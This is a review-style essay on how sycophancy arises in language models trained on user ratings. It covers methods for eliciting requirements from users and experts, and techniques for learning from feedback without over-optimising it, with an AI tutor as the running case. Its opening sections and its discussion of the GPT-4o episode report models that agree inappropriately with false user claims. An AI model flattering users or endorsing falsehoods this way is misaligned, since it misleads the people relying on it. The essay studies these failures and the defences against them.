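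After 1,000 steps of training, the models whose judges emphasised the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for the opposite values, a gap that had grown steadily during training. With a neutral judge the rate was 37.89%, so emphasising the values added only about two points. The researchers had picked values that seemed especially likely to cause trouble. When they picked 20 at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant instructions can increase sycophancy, but not how often this happens.

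Training a model to be warm can also make it less reliable, even without a judge or any preferences. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 messages and replies from real conversations and rewrote the replies to be warmer while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Error rates on tests of factual, medical and conspiracy-related questions rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. When the user stated a false belief, the increase was 11 points.

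The researchers also rewrote the same replies in a cold style and fine-tuned two of the models on them. Error rates changed little or fell, so warmth was a more likely cause than fine-tuning in general. Most of the warm models scored about the same as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on these tests would have missed the problem.

Users' preferences may still lead a developer to make a model warm, as when GPT-4o's subscribers asked for its warmth back. The results of Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a developer who agrees should test how the warmer model responds to users who are wrong.

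Agreement can also increase without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message from an invented user, with or without a one-paragraph profile of that user. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average when it came directly before the message. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and the effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

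A tutor that stores notes on a student's beliefs and worries might therefore become more agreeable towards her even if she never rates anything. This also makes it more plausible that changes to ChatGPT's memory contributed to the GPT-4o episode, as OpenAI had suspected from some cases. But the profiles were synthetic, and a real memory may hold less or include irrelevant details.

### Why a weak preference can still matter

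The amplification argument concerns how training changes a model, so it can be right even if most sycophancy begins earlier. Meta's figures are close to the 60% preference that training turned into 98% agreement in the example. When one reply was more agreeable than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and a little over 52% of the time in Community Alignment. If a model starts by choosing the more agreeable reply half the time, and training is as strong as in that example (λ = 0.1), the formula predicts that it will end up choosing that reply about 97% of the time for the first two datasets and 73% for the third.

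These figures are illustrations, because they treat agreeableness as the only difference between replies. Much of the added agreement would also be warranted. If a reward model could tell valid claims from invalid ones, it might learn to reward agreement mostly with the valid ones. Otherwise, it might learn to reward agreement in general.

Collecting more ratings would not remove a bias that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same point about raters who work under stress, though it presents a hypothesis without data.

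The fall in some of Tülu 3's scores is consistent with the amplification argument, under which agreement can also fall if agreeing replies tend to receive lower rewards. The open models also had fairly limited training, with only one pass through their preference pairs. A company can keep optimising against a reward model for much longer.

None of these studies trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product. The people who build a curated dataset choose the prompts and collect a judgement on each pair of responses, whereas live ratings come only from the few users who press a button. OpenAI also hasn't published how much weight it gave such ratings.

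Yang and colleagues asked where sycophancy comes from, while OpenAI had to explain why one version of GPT-4o was so much more sycophantic than the one before it. SFT may explain why GPT-4o was already inclined to agree, but it does not easily explain a sudden increase, because the earlier version had been through SFT too. OpenAI's explanation, that several changes including the thumbs reward combined to cause the increase, remains plausible. If both accounts are right, a company that removes thumbs from its reward will avoid one source of sycophancy, but its model will still be somewhat sycophantic.

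### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Retraining GPT-4o's April update without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would answer the question only for that update. A more general test could use the method of Blank and colleagues, who changed the labels but kept the replies the same.

A company with live ratings could fine-tune two copies of a model, one on its usual examples and the other on the same examples with inappropriate agreement edited out. Each copy would then write pairs of replies to the same real prompts. Both replies in a pair would come from the same copy, so the company would avoid the hidden difference between teachers that affected OLMo 3.

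The company would label each set of pairs in three ways: with a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with a reward model trained on the choices of paid annotators who had checked the users' claims, and at random. It would train each copy on each set of labels, at several strengths, and measure how often the resulting models deferred to false claims and gave in to objections. It would compare them on questions where they had been equally certain of their answers. The company could do all of this with stored conversations, so it would not have to release a sycophantic model.

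If users' preferences are the main cause, the models trained on thumbs should agree inappropriately more often than those trained on the annotators' choices, and the difference should grow with stronger training. If SFT matters more, inappropriate agreement should vary more between the two starting copies than between the sets of labels. An increase in inappropriate agreement under random labels would suggest that the training procedure itself contributes. The amplification formula also predicts that training on thumbs will harm the edited copy less, because that copy starts out agreeing with false claims less often.

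## Can developers find requirements by asking users?

Comparing sets of training labels can show a company why its tutor agrees with students too often, but not when the tutor should agree or how much help it should give. Software developers have faced questions like these for decades, and the field of requirements engineering deals with them. Its practitioners question the people a system will affect, watch them work and show them early versions, a process they call *requirement elicitation*.

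### What an interview adds to a rating

If a student gives a hint a thumbs-down, an interviewer can ask what she was trying to do, why the hint didn't help and when she would have wanted one. The interviewer can also talk to people who never rate anything, such as the teacher who has to build on this topic next month. Their answers may conflict, which the rating can't show because only the student gives it. For example, the student may want to finish by ten o'clock, while the teacher wants her to struggle for a while first.

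Users leave a lot unsaid even in interviews. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) studied twelve interviews about work at the cybersecurity company eSentire. The interviews lasted about an hour each and averaged almost 9,000 words. The reported figures imply that they contained only about 16 explicit requests for new software in total. People mostly described their work and its annoyances, and left someone else to work out what would help.

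The researchers gave a language model a list of the company's existing tools and had it look for these unstated needs. One interviewee wanted information about analysts' performance in one place. The model's suggestions included software to screen recordings of the analysts' calls, a job that took two hours per analyst each month. Two experts at the company rated 75% of such suggestions as likely to save time. But the time saved matters most to whoever listens to the calls. The analysts might object to the screening for other reasons, and someone would have to ask them to find out.

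The model also listed requests that nobody had made. Of the explicit requests it listed, 73% were real at the best of four randomness settings and 41% at the worst. A company that uses a model to summarise its interviews therefore needs to check the summaries against the transcripts.

Human interviewers make mistakes too. *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) lists the known weaknesses of interviews: interviewers favour information that fits what they already know, interviewing takes time and skill, and people use the same words differently. For example, a student who asks the tutor to "explain it properly" may want every line of working, while her teacher would take the phrase to mean explaining why the method works.

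Watching users can reveal things they don't think to mention. A researcher who sits beside students doing homework might see them paste the tutor's hint into another chatbot to get the answer. But watching doesn't show why they do it, and students may behave better with an adult in the room.

Scenarios make a discussion concrete. The company might describe a student who has failed twice at the same step late in the evening, and ask teachers what the tutor should do. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) point out in *PolicyPad* that law, medicine and business train people on cases like this, and that cases help groups find common ground. But scenarios cover only situations somebody has thought of.

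A prototype, which can be a rough working version or a few sample replies, helps people who can't describe what they want but recognise it when they see it. However, they may judge only what they are shown, and the example may change their idea of what matters.

### Criteria that change as people judge

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues saw this happen when they built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). The developer chooses criteria, with suggestions from GPT-4, and the tool writes several possible checks for each one. The developer then grades a sample of outputs thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades.

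Nine practitioners each spent up to 40 minutes using EvalGen, a tool for evaluating model outputs. In the standard task, a model had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*.

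Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, but the tool required them to restart the process to do so. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. One participant gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

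Participants also meant different things by the same criterion. All of them wanted to keep hashtags out of the answers. One took this to mean that the model should ignore "#Nike" completely, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the "#" character, which suited only the second. Grading more answers would not have helped the first, because every check EvalGen had written for that criterion had the same flaw.

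This small study gave experienced developers one short task, without time for many rounds. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because participants were adapting them to what the model did. They compare the process to the way courts keep refining their standards as new cases arrive.

Because of drift, if a company finalizes its tests before anyone has seen the tutor's replies, the tests will miss things people notice only later. But if it keeps changing the tests, it can't tell whether this month's tutor is better than last month's unless it regrades the old replies whenever it changes a criterion.

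### Discovery or mere reaction?

The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised it was too strict. They may also have lowered their standard to one the model could meet. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) investigated such changes in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They asked people for criteria twice, first when they had seen only the task and again after they had seen three models' answers. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had previously had help with diet or maths, and gave the same tasks to five language models.

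Some changes to the rules look like discoveries. A dietitian added a rule against diets she considered harmful after an answer about losing weight recommended them. She already had professional reasons for the rule but hadn't realised she needed to state it. A maths teacher added that a hint should cover only the first step until the student has completed it. One of the language models added nearly the opposite rule, that the response should set out the next steps. A company that let a model write the tests for its AI tutor could easily end up rewarding the tutor for giving too much away.

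Other changes look more like reactions to the examples. The maths teachers wrote no criteria about visual formatting before seeing any answers, but an average of 1.8 each afterwards. The dietitians had written an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the client follow-up questions, and they added or revised only 0.6 after seeing the answers, although the earlier ones still stood. The experts, the lay users and the models all began to favour features in the answers, such as headings and lists. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general pattern.

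The study cannot separate the two explanations, because every participant in a field saw the same answers. A company could do better by showing different teachers replies from different versions of the tutor. If teachers who saw different replies propose the same new rule, the rule probably reflects something about teaching. The company could also ask each teacher what would go wrong for a student if the tutor broke the rule. The teacher who wanted hints to stop at the first step could presumably answer that more easily than one who had only come to like bullet points.

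Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking experts for criteria before they see any outputs and, if there is money, bringing them back later to look for errors and omissions. Lay users can contribute during ordinary usability tests. Nobody has yet tested whether this order produces better evaluations, but a written record of the experts' initial criteria lets the developer see each later change and ask about it.

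### Letting the model ask the questions

Interviews cost too much to hold with every user, so researchers have tried having a language model conduct them. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call their method *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. They describe the aim as minimising

α × cost + β × disagreement,

where cost is the user's time and effort, disagreement is how far the model's decisions differ from the ones the user would have made, and α and β set how much each matters. A thumbs-up has almost no cost but can leave a lot of disagreement. A long interview does the reverse.

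In their experiment, GPT-4 questioned each person for five minutes, basing each question on the earlier answers. In one version it asked the person to judge borderline cases it had invented, in another it asked yes-or-no questions, and in a third it asked open questions. The topic was which articles the person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. The person then judged new cases, and GPT-4 used the transcript to predict those judgments. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no.

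The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of subject and method. Asking people questions worked better than having them write a paragraph about their preferences in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than the written paragraph on all three subjects, although the result for the moral questions could have been due to chance. People found answering questions no more tiring than writing, and often less tiring.

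In the email results, predictions based on people's own written descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about those people. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". This person had stated a rule without thinking of the exceptions, and a borderline case would have exposed the mistake.

A model that asks questions might also influence the answers. Li and colleagues compared the final judgements of people the model had questioned with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and saw no difference between the groups. This is reassuring about a five-minute conversation, but it provides little evidence about a tutor that questions the same student all year. Comparing groups would also miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

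Later researchers have trained models to ask better questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), a model learning someone's taste in films asked first about genre and era, then about details such as humour and atmosphere. *TO-GATE* (2025) uses training that penalises ineffective questions, but tests it on conversations generated by GPT-4 and notes that real people may differ. Li and colleagues had found that simulated people were good substitutes for real ones on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions, so this limitation matters most when the requirements concern values.

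Tests of models as interviewers for software requirements have given very different results. Korn and colleagues tried a GPT-4o chatbot in 33 simulated interviews. It uncovered up to 73.7% of the requirements and made about as many mistakes as human interviewers. In a newer test, *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven models interviewed a simulated customer about each of 101 planned websites. The customer, played by GPT-5.1, opened with a short request and had a hidden list of further requirements. The best model uncovered 32% of these hidden requirements.

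The two figures measure different things. Korn and colleagues counted all the requirements, while Jin and colleagues counted only those missing from the opening request, which are the ones an interview is meant to uncover. Asking the models to reason before each question shortened the interviews but did not reliably uncover more requirements. The models found some requirements about a site's content and behaviour, but almost none about its visual style. Style is also where people are most likely to need an example to know what they want, so showing the customer two designs might work better than asking another question.

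### Requirements that nobody writes down

A developer doesn't have to uncover every requirement if the model meets some of them without being told. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often this happens. They collected 20 plausible requirements each for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each of their main prompts stated ten of a task's requirements and left out the rest. They then used automatic checks, which agreed with human judgements about 96% of the time, to determine which requirements the outputs met.

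When a prompt left a requirement out, the models met it 22.6% less often on average. But in 41.1% of cases, they still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements, at 70.7%, and much worse, at 22.9%, on conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances, such as reminding travellers about visas when they are going abroad.

The tutor's most important rules are conditional. How much help it should give depends on whether the student has tried the problem, is checking a finished solution or lacks a skill the problem requires. A model is unlikely to guess these rules, but an interviewer can find them by asking about exceptions.

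A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop meeting it when the model is updated. In new versions, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce easy-to-skim text when the prompt didn't ask for it. A developer who had never written this requirement down would have had no test for it, and would have heard about the change from users.

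Putting everything in the prompt creates another problem. As the number of instructions grew, models followed each one less reliably, with accuracy falling by up to 19%. Searching for the requirements that each model needed to be told improved accuracy by 4.8% on average over other methods and could also make prompts much shorter. A company can therefore leave requirements the model already meets out of the prompt, as long as its tests keep checking every requirement it cares about.

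### Experts who draft and test rules together

Feng and colleagues studied how experts write such rules as a group. From January to April 2024, they worked with OpenAI to run 19 online workshops with nine mental-health specialists. The specialists sorted examples of what people ask chatbots about mental health, then proposed, merged and voted on rules for the replies. They kept wanting to see how a model would behave under a rule they had just written, but had no quick way to find out.

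PolicyPad lets a small group write rules in a shared document. Each person can try the current rules on realistic cases in a private panel, then add a revealing reply to the document for the others to discuss. This makes drift useful, because a surprising reply leads to a better rule while the people who wrote the rule are still working together.

Eight groups, with 22 experts in mental health or law, tested the system. Compared with a simpler tool, it led them to write more rules that were new relative to published ones such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Some of the new rules specified more precisely when a model should refer someone to a human professional. Others required it to ask for important facts early in the conversation. New rules aren't necessarily good ones, and the study doesn't show that people with legal or mental-health problems were better off. Participants needed professional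 experience and advanced training, so the groups didn't represent the client's point of view. A therapist may know what tends to help but may not know what it's like to be referred at night to an office that is closed until morning.

### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public as well as experts. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They turned the rules with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

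The organisers left out proposals that divided the participants, such as one to put the common good above individual rights. They then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests and was about as capable as the other. It was a research model, but Anthropic later took a principle about disability rights from the project and added it to the constitution for its Claude models.

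OpenAI's collective alignment project in 2025 asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to questions on which values differ, and to give their reasons. OpenAI found that their choices mostly agreed with its Model Spec, and revised the document in some places where they didn't. It did not adopt everything participants favoured. It kept its restrictions on political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of mass persuasion, and put off allowing erotica for adults until it had done more work.

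Both companies had defensible reasons for what they left out. A principle that half the participants oppose is a poor basis for a shared product, and a developer may know about risks that a survey doesn't cover. But the companies also chose the questions, the participants and the standard for acceptance. This kind of public input is only advisory. If a company publishes what it rejected and why, outsiders can at least see whether it accepted only the views it already held.

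### How far to trust what people say they want

People can be wrong about what will help them. In the study by Bastani and colleagues, the students harmed by the ordinary chat tutor hadn't noticed the harm, so they couldn't have told an interviewer about it. People also describe themselves as they would like to be. A student may sincerely tell an interviewer that she wants hints, then demand the answer the night before a deadline, much as impulses override reflective preferences in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Asking about the last time she used the tutor leaves less room for idealising than asking what she generally prefers.

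A small sample of interviews can easily miss a problem that affects few students. If a problem affects 10% of students, twelve randomly chosen interviews have a 28% chance of including none of them. If it affects 2%, the chance is 78%, and the company would need about 149 interviews to be 95% sure of meeting at least one. Ratings help the company choose whom to interview. It can look for students who complained, students whose use suddenly changed and a few who seem content.

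### From a complaint to a second trial

Suppose the tutoring company notices 60 similar comments in a month, such as "I asked if this was right and it gave me another hint." The company interviews eight of the students who wrote them, four students who hadn't complained, and four teachers.

The students have finished their homework and want to check it before handing it in. Several had gone to another chatbot, which confirmed the answer but also showed them a full solution. The teachers are happy for the tutor to check finished work, but if there is a mistake, two want it to point out the wrong line and two want students to look for it themselves. One teacher worries that students will type in guesses until the tutor says yes.

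The company writes a rule that deals with each of these points:

*When a student shows a complete solution, say whether it is correct. If it isn't, ask the student to find the mistake. If the next attempt is also wrong, point out the first wrong line. Do not confirm an answer that comes without working.*

Next to the rule, the specification records the reason for it, which is to let students check their work without the tutor doing it for them. Anyone who later meets an unexpected case can then judge what the rule was for.

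Next, teachers who haven't seen the new tutor write 30 test conversations. Ten contain a correct solution, ten a mistake and ten only an answer. The old tutor handles 11 properly and the new one handles 26. In three of its four failures, the new tutor rejects a correct solution because the student used an unusual method, so the company adds more examples of those methods and tests again.

The company then tries the new tutor in 40 randomly chosen classes and keeps the old one in 40 others. After six weeks, the complaints have almost disappeared and thumbs-ups have risen. But on an exam taken without the tutor, the classes with the new version score four points lower than the others, a larger gap than chance would easily explain.

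A designer reads conversations from those classes and finds that some students were guessing, as the teacher had predicted. They had learned to copy out a full page of working, change one number and resubmit it until the tutor approved. The company adds a condition that after two failed checks, the tutor asks the student to explain the doubtful line before checking another attempt. It then writes ten more test conversations based on what these students did and starts another trial.

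## How can feedback guide a model without becoming its target?

In the tutoring company's first trial, thumbs-ups rose while exam scores fell. Training the tutor to earn more thumbs-ups would probably have lowered scores further. But the company still needed feedback, because it had learned from students' complaints that a rule was missing. Developers can learn from an imperfect signal in several ways without simply maximising it.

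### Treating the reward as evidence

People usually write a reward for an AI system with particular situations in mind, so it may work well in those situations and badly in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the reward people intended.

Let w be the reward the designer wrote and r a reward they might have intended. V(w, r) measures how well a system trained on w would do in the design situations, judged by r. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in those situations:

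P(w | r) = exp(β × V(w, r)) / Σₛ exp(β × V(s, r)).

The sum covers every reward s the designer could have written, and β is higher for a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention:

P(r | w) ∝ P(w | r) × P(r).

Suppose an engineer inherits a tutor with a reward for pleasing students. She thinks it equally likely that the designers wanted students to be pleased or to learn, and that they could have written a reward for either goal. If they tested the tutor only on lessons where both rewards lead to the same behaviour, their choice of reward leaves the odds even. Now suppose they also tested it on students who begged for solutions, where the behaviour each reward produces scores 1 by its own goal and 0 by the other. With β = 3, designers who wanted pleased students would write the pleasing reward 95% of the time, and designers who wanted learning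 would write it 5% of the time. The engineer can then be 95% confident that the designers wanted students to be pleased.

In the paper's best-known example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, but forgets that it may also meet lava. The design situations contained no lava, so any reward value for lava would have produced the same behaviour in them. The robot therefore can't infer from the missing penalty that lava is harmless. It plans for the worst of the plausible rewards and avoids the lava.

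A tutor could be cautious in the same way. Suppose a full solution scores 9 for pleasing the student and 1 for learning, while a hint scores 4 and 8. If both goals are plausible, the tutor should give the hint, because its worst score is 4 and the full solution's is 1.

A system that assumes the worst about everything unfamiliar may be too cautious to be of much use. The method also cannot consider intentions that nobody included as possibilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it in small simulated worlds, and a language model has far too many possible rewards to compare them all. But a company can apply the reasoning without running the algorithm. For example, thumbs-ups from students checking finished homework are evidence about how to help with checking, but much weaker evidence about how to teach a new topic.

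### Limiting how far training goes

The usual protection against over-optimisation is a KL penalty on moving away from the starting model. Using it means assuming that the starting model behaves acceptably and that small changes are safer than large ones.

The second assumption fails when a change is harmful but rare. Suppose the tutor used to give a certain harmful reply 1% of the time, and now always gives it to 2% of students while treating everyone else as before. The KL divergence is 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09. If a harmless change of tone instead made every reply the tutor now gives twice as probable as before, the divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69, and the penalty would be over seven times as large.

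Another option is to stop training early, and Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, and a reward by the value it gives each of those actions. Each reward then points in a direction in the space of possible behaviour, and two rewards that point the same way rank all policies identically. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, training on the proxy at first raises both. Eventually the policy reaches a limit, such as already taking an action every time, and has to change direction to keep raising the proxy, after which the true reward may fall.

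Suppose the developer knows that the two rewards are at most θ apart, and that training is currently changing the policy at an angle a to the proxy. The proxy then rises at cos a times its fastest possible rate. In the worst case, the true reward points a further θ away, so it starts to fall when a + θ passes 90°, which is when cos a drops below sin θ. The developer should therefore stop when

proxy gained per unit of change in behaviour < sin θ × the fastest possible rate.

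Training stops when the proxy's rate of increase falls to half its maximum if θ is 30°, or to about 17% of its maximum if θ is 10°.

In Karwowski and colleagues' simulated worlds, this rule prevented every fall in the true reward. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any reward within the angle θ might fall. If the true reward is further away than the developer assumed, training can do as much damage as it would without the rule, whereas overestimating θ only makes training stop too soon.

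Karwowski and colleagues also found the policy that does best in the worst case, without following a particular training path. It maximises

movement along the proxy − tan θ × movement sideways.

With θ at 30°, a policy that moves 10 units along the proxy and 4 sideways scores 7.7. A policy that moves 11 along and 8 sideways scores only 6.4, despite its higher proxy reward. As in inverse reward design, the developer plans for a set of plausible rewards instead of trusting one.

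Calculating these quantities for a language model would be expensive and imprecise. The more practical suggestion is to treat the stopping point as a sign that the developer needs more information about the true reward. Expert judgement can help estimate θ, and so could an occasional exam in the tutor's case.

### Correcting the reward for one known fault

A developer who knows which fault to prevent can change the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever a reply agrees with a user's false claim, and they work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. As in their amplification argument, let λ be the strength of the KL penalty and w = e^(r/λ) the weight that training gives a reply with reward r. If W₁ is the average weight of the starting model's agreeing replies and W₀ that of its corrections, the penalty is

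λ × ln(W₁ / W₀),

or zero if that is negative. When raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time and there are only two replies, the penalty comes to 0.41, which exactly cancels the agreeing reply's lead. A model that agreed half the time before training still agrees half the time afterwards, instead of 98%.

Many policies would meet this condition, including one that learned nothing. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of these, their policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced, so it keeps as much as possible of what the model learned from people's other preferences.

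The guarantee is only relative to the starting model. Yang and colleagues found that small open models were already quite sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, and this correction would leave them that way. The correction also needs a detector that recognises agreement and a way to know that the user's claim is false. Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit the detector's mistakes, since a reply can endorse a claim by omission.

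The paper does not test the correction in a full training run. It cites experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the responses selected by best-of-n sampling less sycophantic. It is still unknown whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of a model's other qualities than a cruder penalty does.

### Asking for the rating later

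A student who rates a hint straight away has to guess whether it will help, so the tutor can raise the rating by making the student too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove this incentive by showing evaluators the consequences before they give a rating. A model simulates these consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow.

In the experiments, evaluators judged advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses after seeing a plausible outcome of following it. Models trained on these judgements served users better than models trained on immediate ratings, both in simulation and in tests with people. The paper also argues mathematically that the method can help even if the AI predicts the outcomes itself, because the rating no longer depends on what the AI led the user to expect.

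A simulation can show only the consequences it covers. If the tutor's simulator ends when the student hands in the homework, giving full solutions will still look excellent.

A live product has real consequences that can be measured, but they are hard to link to a particular reply. Suppose exam scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a 4-point difference between two versions of the tutor takes about 225 students in each group, or more if students in the same class tend to get similar scores. Detecting the effect of a single hint that changes scores by a tenth of a point takes about 360,000 in each group. Delayed results such as exam scores are therefore much better suited to deciding whether to release a version than to rewarding individual replies.

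The company could instead ask students for their opinion later, but those who have stopped using the tutor may not answer. Some people never discover a mistake, as Sharma and colleagues saw with Claude users who had acted on false beliefs. The assistant may also have influenced the students by then, so asking later doesn't solve the problem of changing preferences that Carroll and colleagues raised.

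### Learning from the user's next message

Another approach still relies on users' immediate reactions but uses more of the information in them. "You were right until the third line" is more useful than a thumbs-down because it shows what to change. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on such messages without turning them into a score.

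Their method runs the same model twice over a reply it has already written. The first time, the model sees only the conversation up to that reply. The second time, it also sees the user's next message, with an instruction to use it as guidance. For each word or part of a word in the reply, the training signal is

ln(probability with the next message / probability without it).

Training makes a word more likely if its signal is positive and less likely if it is negative. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes but adds a sentence, and the user complains. If a word in the extra sentence had a probability of 60% before the model saw the complaint and 3% afterwards, its signal would be −3.0. Training can then remove the sentence and keep the correct answer.

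The researchers trained four small open models on about 14,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models, containing about 50,000 follow-up messages. The largest, Qwen3-8B, improved slightly on all five tests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares open-ended replies, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller version, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on the same test but did slightly worse on hard maths and coding prompts. The training conversations came from a set that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. When Qwen3-8B learned from a random sample instead, its AlpacaEval gain shrank to 1.4 points, and its score on the hard prompts fell a little.

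The method adapts to individuals much faster. With a simulated user who liked short, casual replies, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted. Such fast adaptation is useful for style but would be dangerous if a user wanted encouragement to gamble.

Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and their theory helps explain it. They show that, under idealised assumptions, the method increases the reward of the user who wrote the message. A student who replies "just tell me the answer" would therefore train the tutor to stop giving her hints. The message contains more information than a thumbs-down, but the student's approval is still the target. The researchers suggest, but did not test, adding principles to the instruction that accompanies the follow-up message, so that the model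 could interpret complaints in light of them.

### Deciding which part of a complaint to learn

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* proposes sorting the points in a user's complaint, which deals with part of the problem. A point changes the model's default behaviour only if every fully correct answer to the original request must satisfy it. If the point describes one of several good ways to answer, a separate component learns when to apply it. The model learns nothing from the rest.

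The system first writes a reply using its default behaviour. The second component then looks at the request and the reply, and either leaves the reply alone or suggests a change.

On MemoryBench, a test that uses simulated feedback, this approach raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, which learns from whole messages, raised it only to 49.6. The second component also had to learn when to leave a reply unchanged. When the researchers trained another model without examples of replies that needed no change, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

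The gains were smaller with feedback from real people. An AI annotator found fully usable feedback in 97% of the simulated tasks but only 50% of the real ones. Matching the types of task narrowed this gap only slightly. The larger of the two models tested improved its win rate by only about one percentage point on new requests from the real conversations. Results with simulated users can therefore make learning from feedback look much easier than it is.

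The sorting also depends on what counts as the original task. If a student asks for the answer and the tutor gives a hint, the model might treat the answer as a required part of a correct reply. If a company wants the tutor to start with hints, it has to give the model the company's tutoring rules as well as the student's request.

### Learning from the work users finish

Users sometimes show what they wanted by doing it themselves. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model this way at Tencent. Their system records the text on either side of the programmer's cursor. Once the programmer moves on, the code between those two pieces of text becomes an example of what the model should have suggested. A second language model trims each example to a manageable length, and further checks remove unsafe or inconsistent code.

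An example taken from a programmer's finished work can teach the model things that no rating contains, such as how a company's internal software works. It also doesn't depend on whether a suggestion looked good at first glance.

Over five months, the share of the model's suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% at Tencent Cloud and from 25.0% to 37.6% among outside users. A model can raise its acceptance rate by making no suggestion when a task is hard. But the share of all code that came from the model also rose inside the company, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so withheld suggestions are unlikely to explain the whole gain. That share grew much less than the acceptance rate, though, so the model may also have been making fewer or shorter suggestions.

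Dong and colleagues go too far in describing these measures as impossible to game. An accepted suggestion may still contain bugs or security holes, as may the kept edits that Cursor tracks. The researchers also used live tests to tune their mixture of training examples, which makes acceptance a target again. They recognise that the finished code may be a temporary compromise. For example, a programmer who switches off a failing check before a deadline would teach the model to do the same.

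### When learning on the job makes a model worse

Most of these studies report a few rounds of training. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied a model that kept learning for weeks. The model, which was very small at 0.6 billion parameters, attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts a judge accepted as successful.

When the model's attempts were judged by the true outcome, its score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. In five runs that each lasted a year, the model judged its own attempts with the help of the user's comments, and the average score ended at 5.

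Kongsilp then built a separate model to score users' reactions. One version scored polite goodbyes as successes. When a simulated shopper who had got nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!", the model gave this the top score. Three of five runs collapsed after one night of training on one to three such mistakes.

The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the result with the true outcome. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. Their lessons were still accurate, but there were probably too few of them.

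Interpreting feedback accurately couldn't help when users didn't know what had happened. In a customer-service test, customers could not see whether the assistant had changed their booking or order. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, those with a larger share of failures among the lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81).

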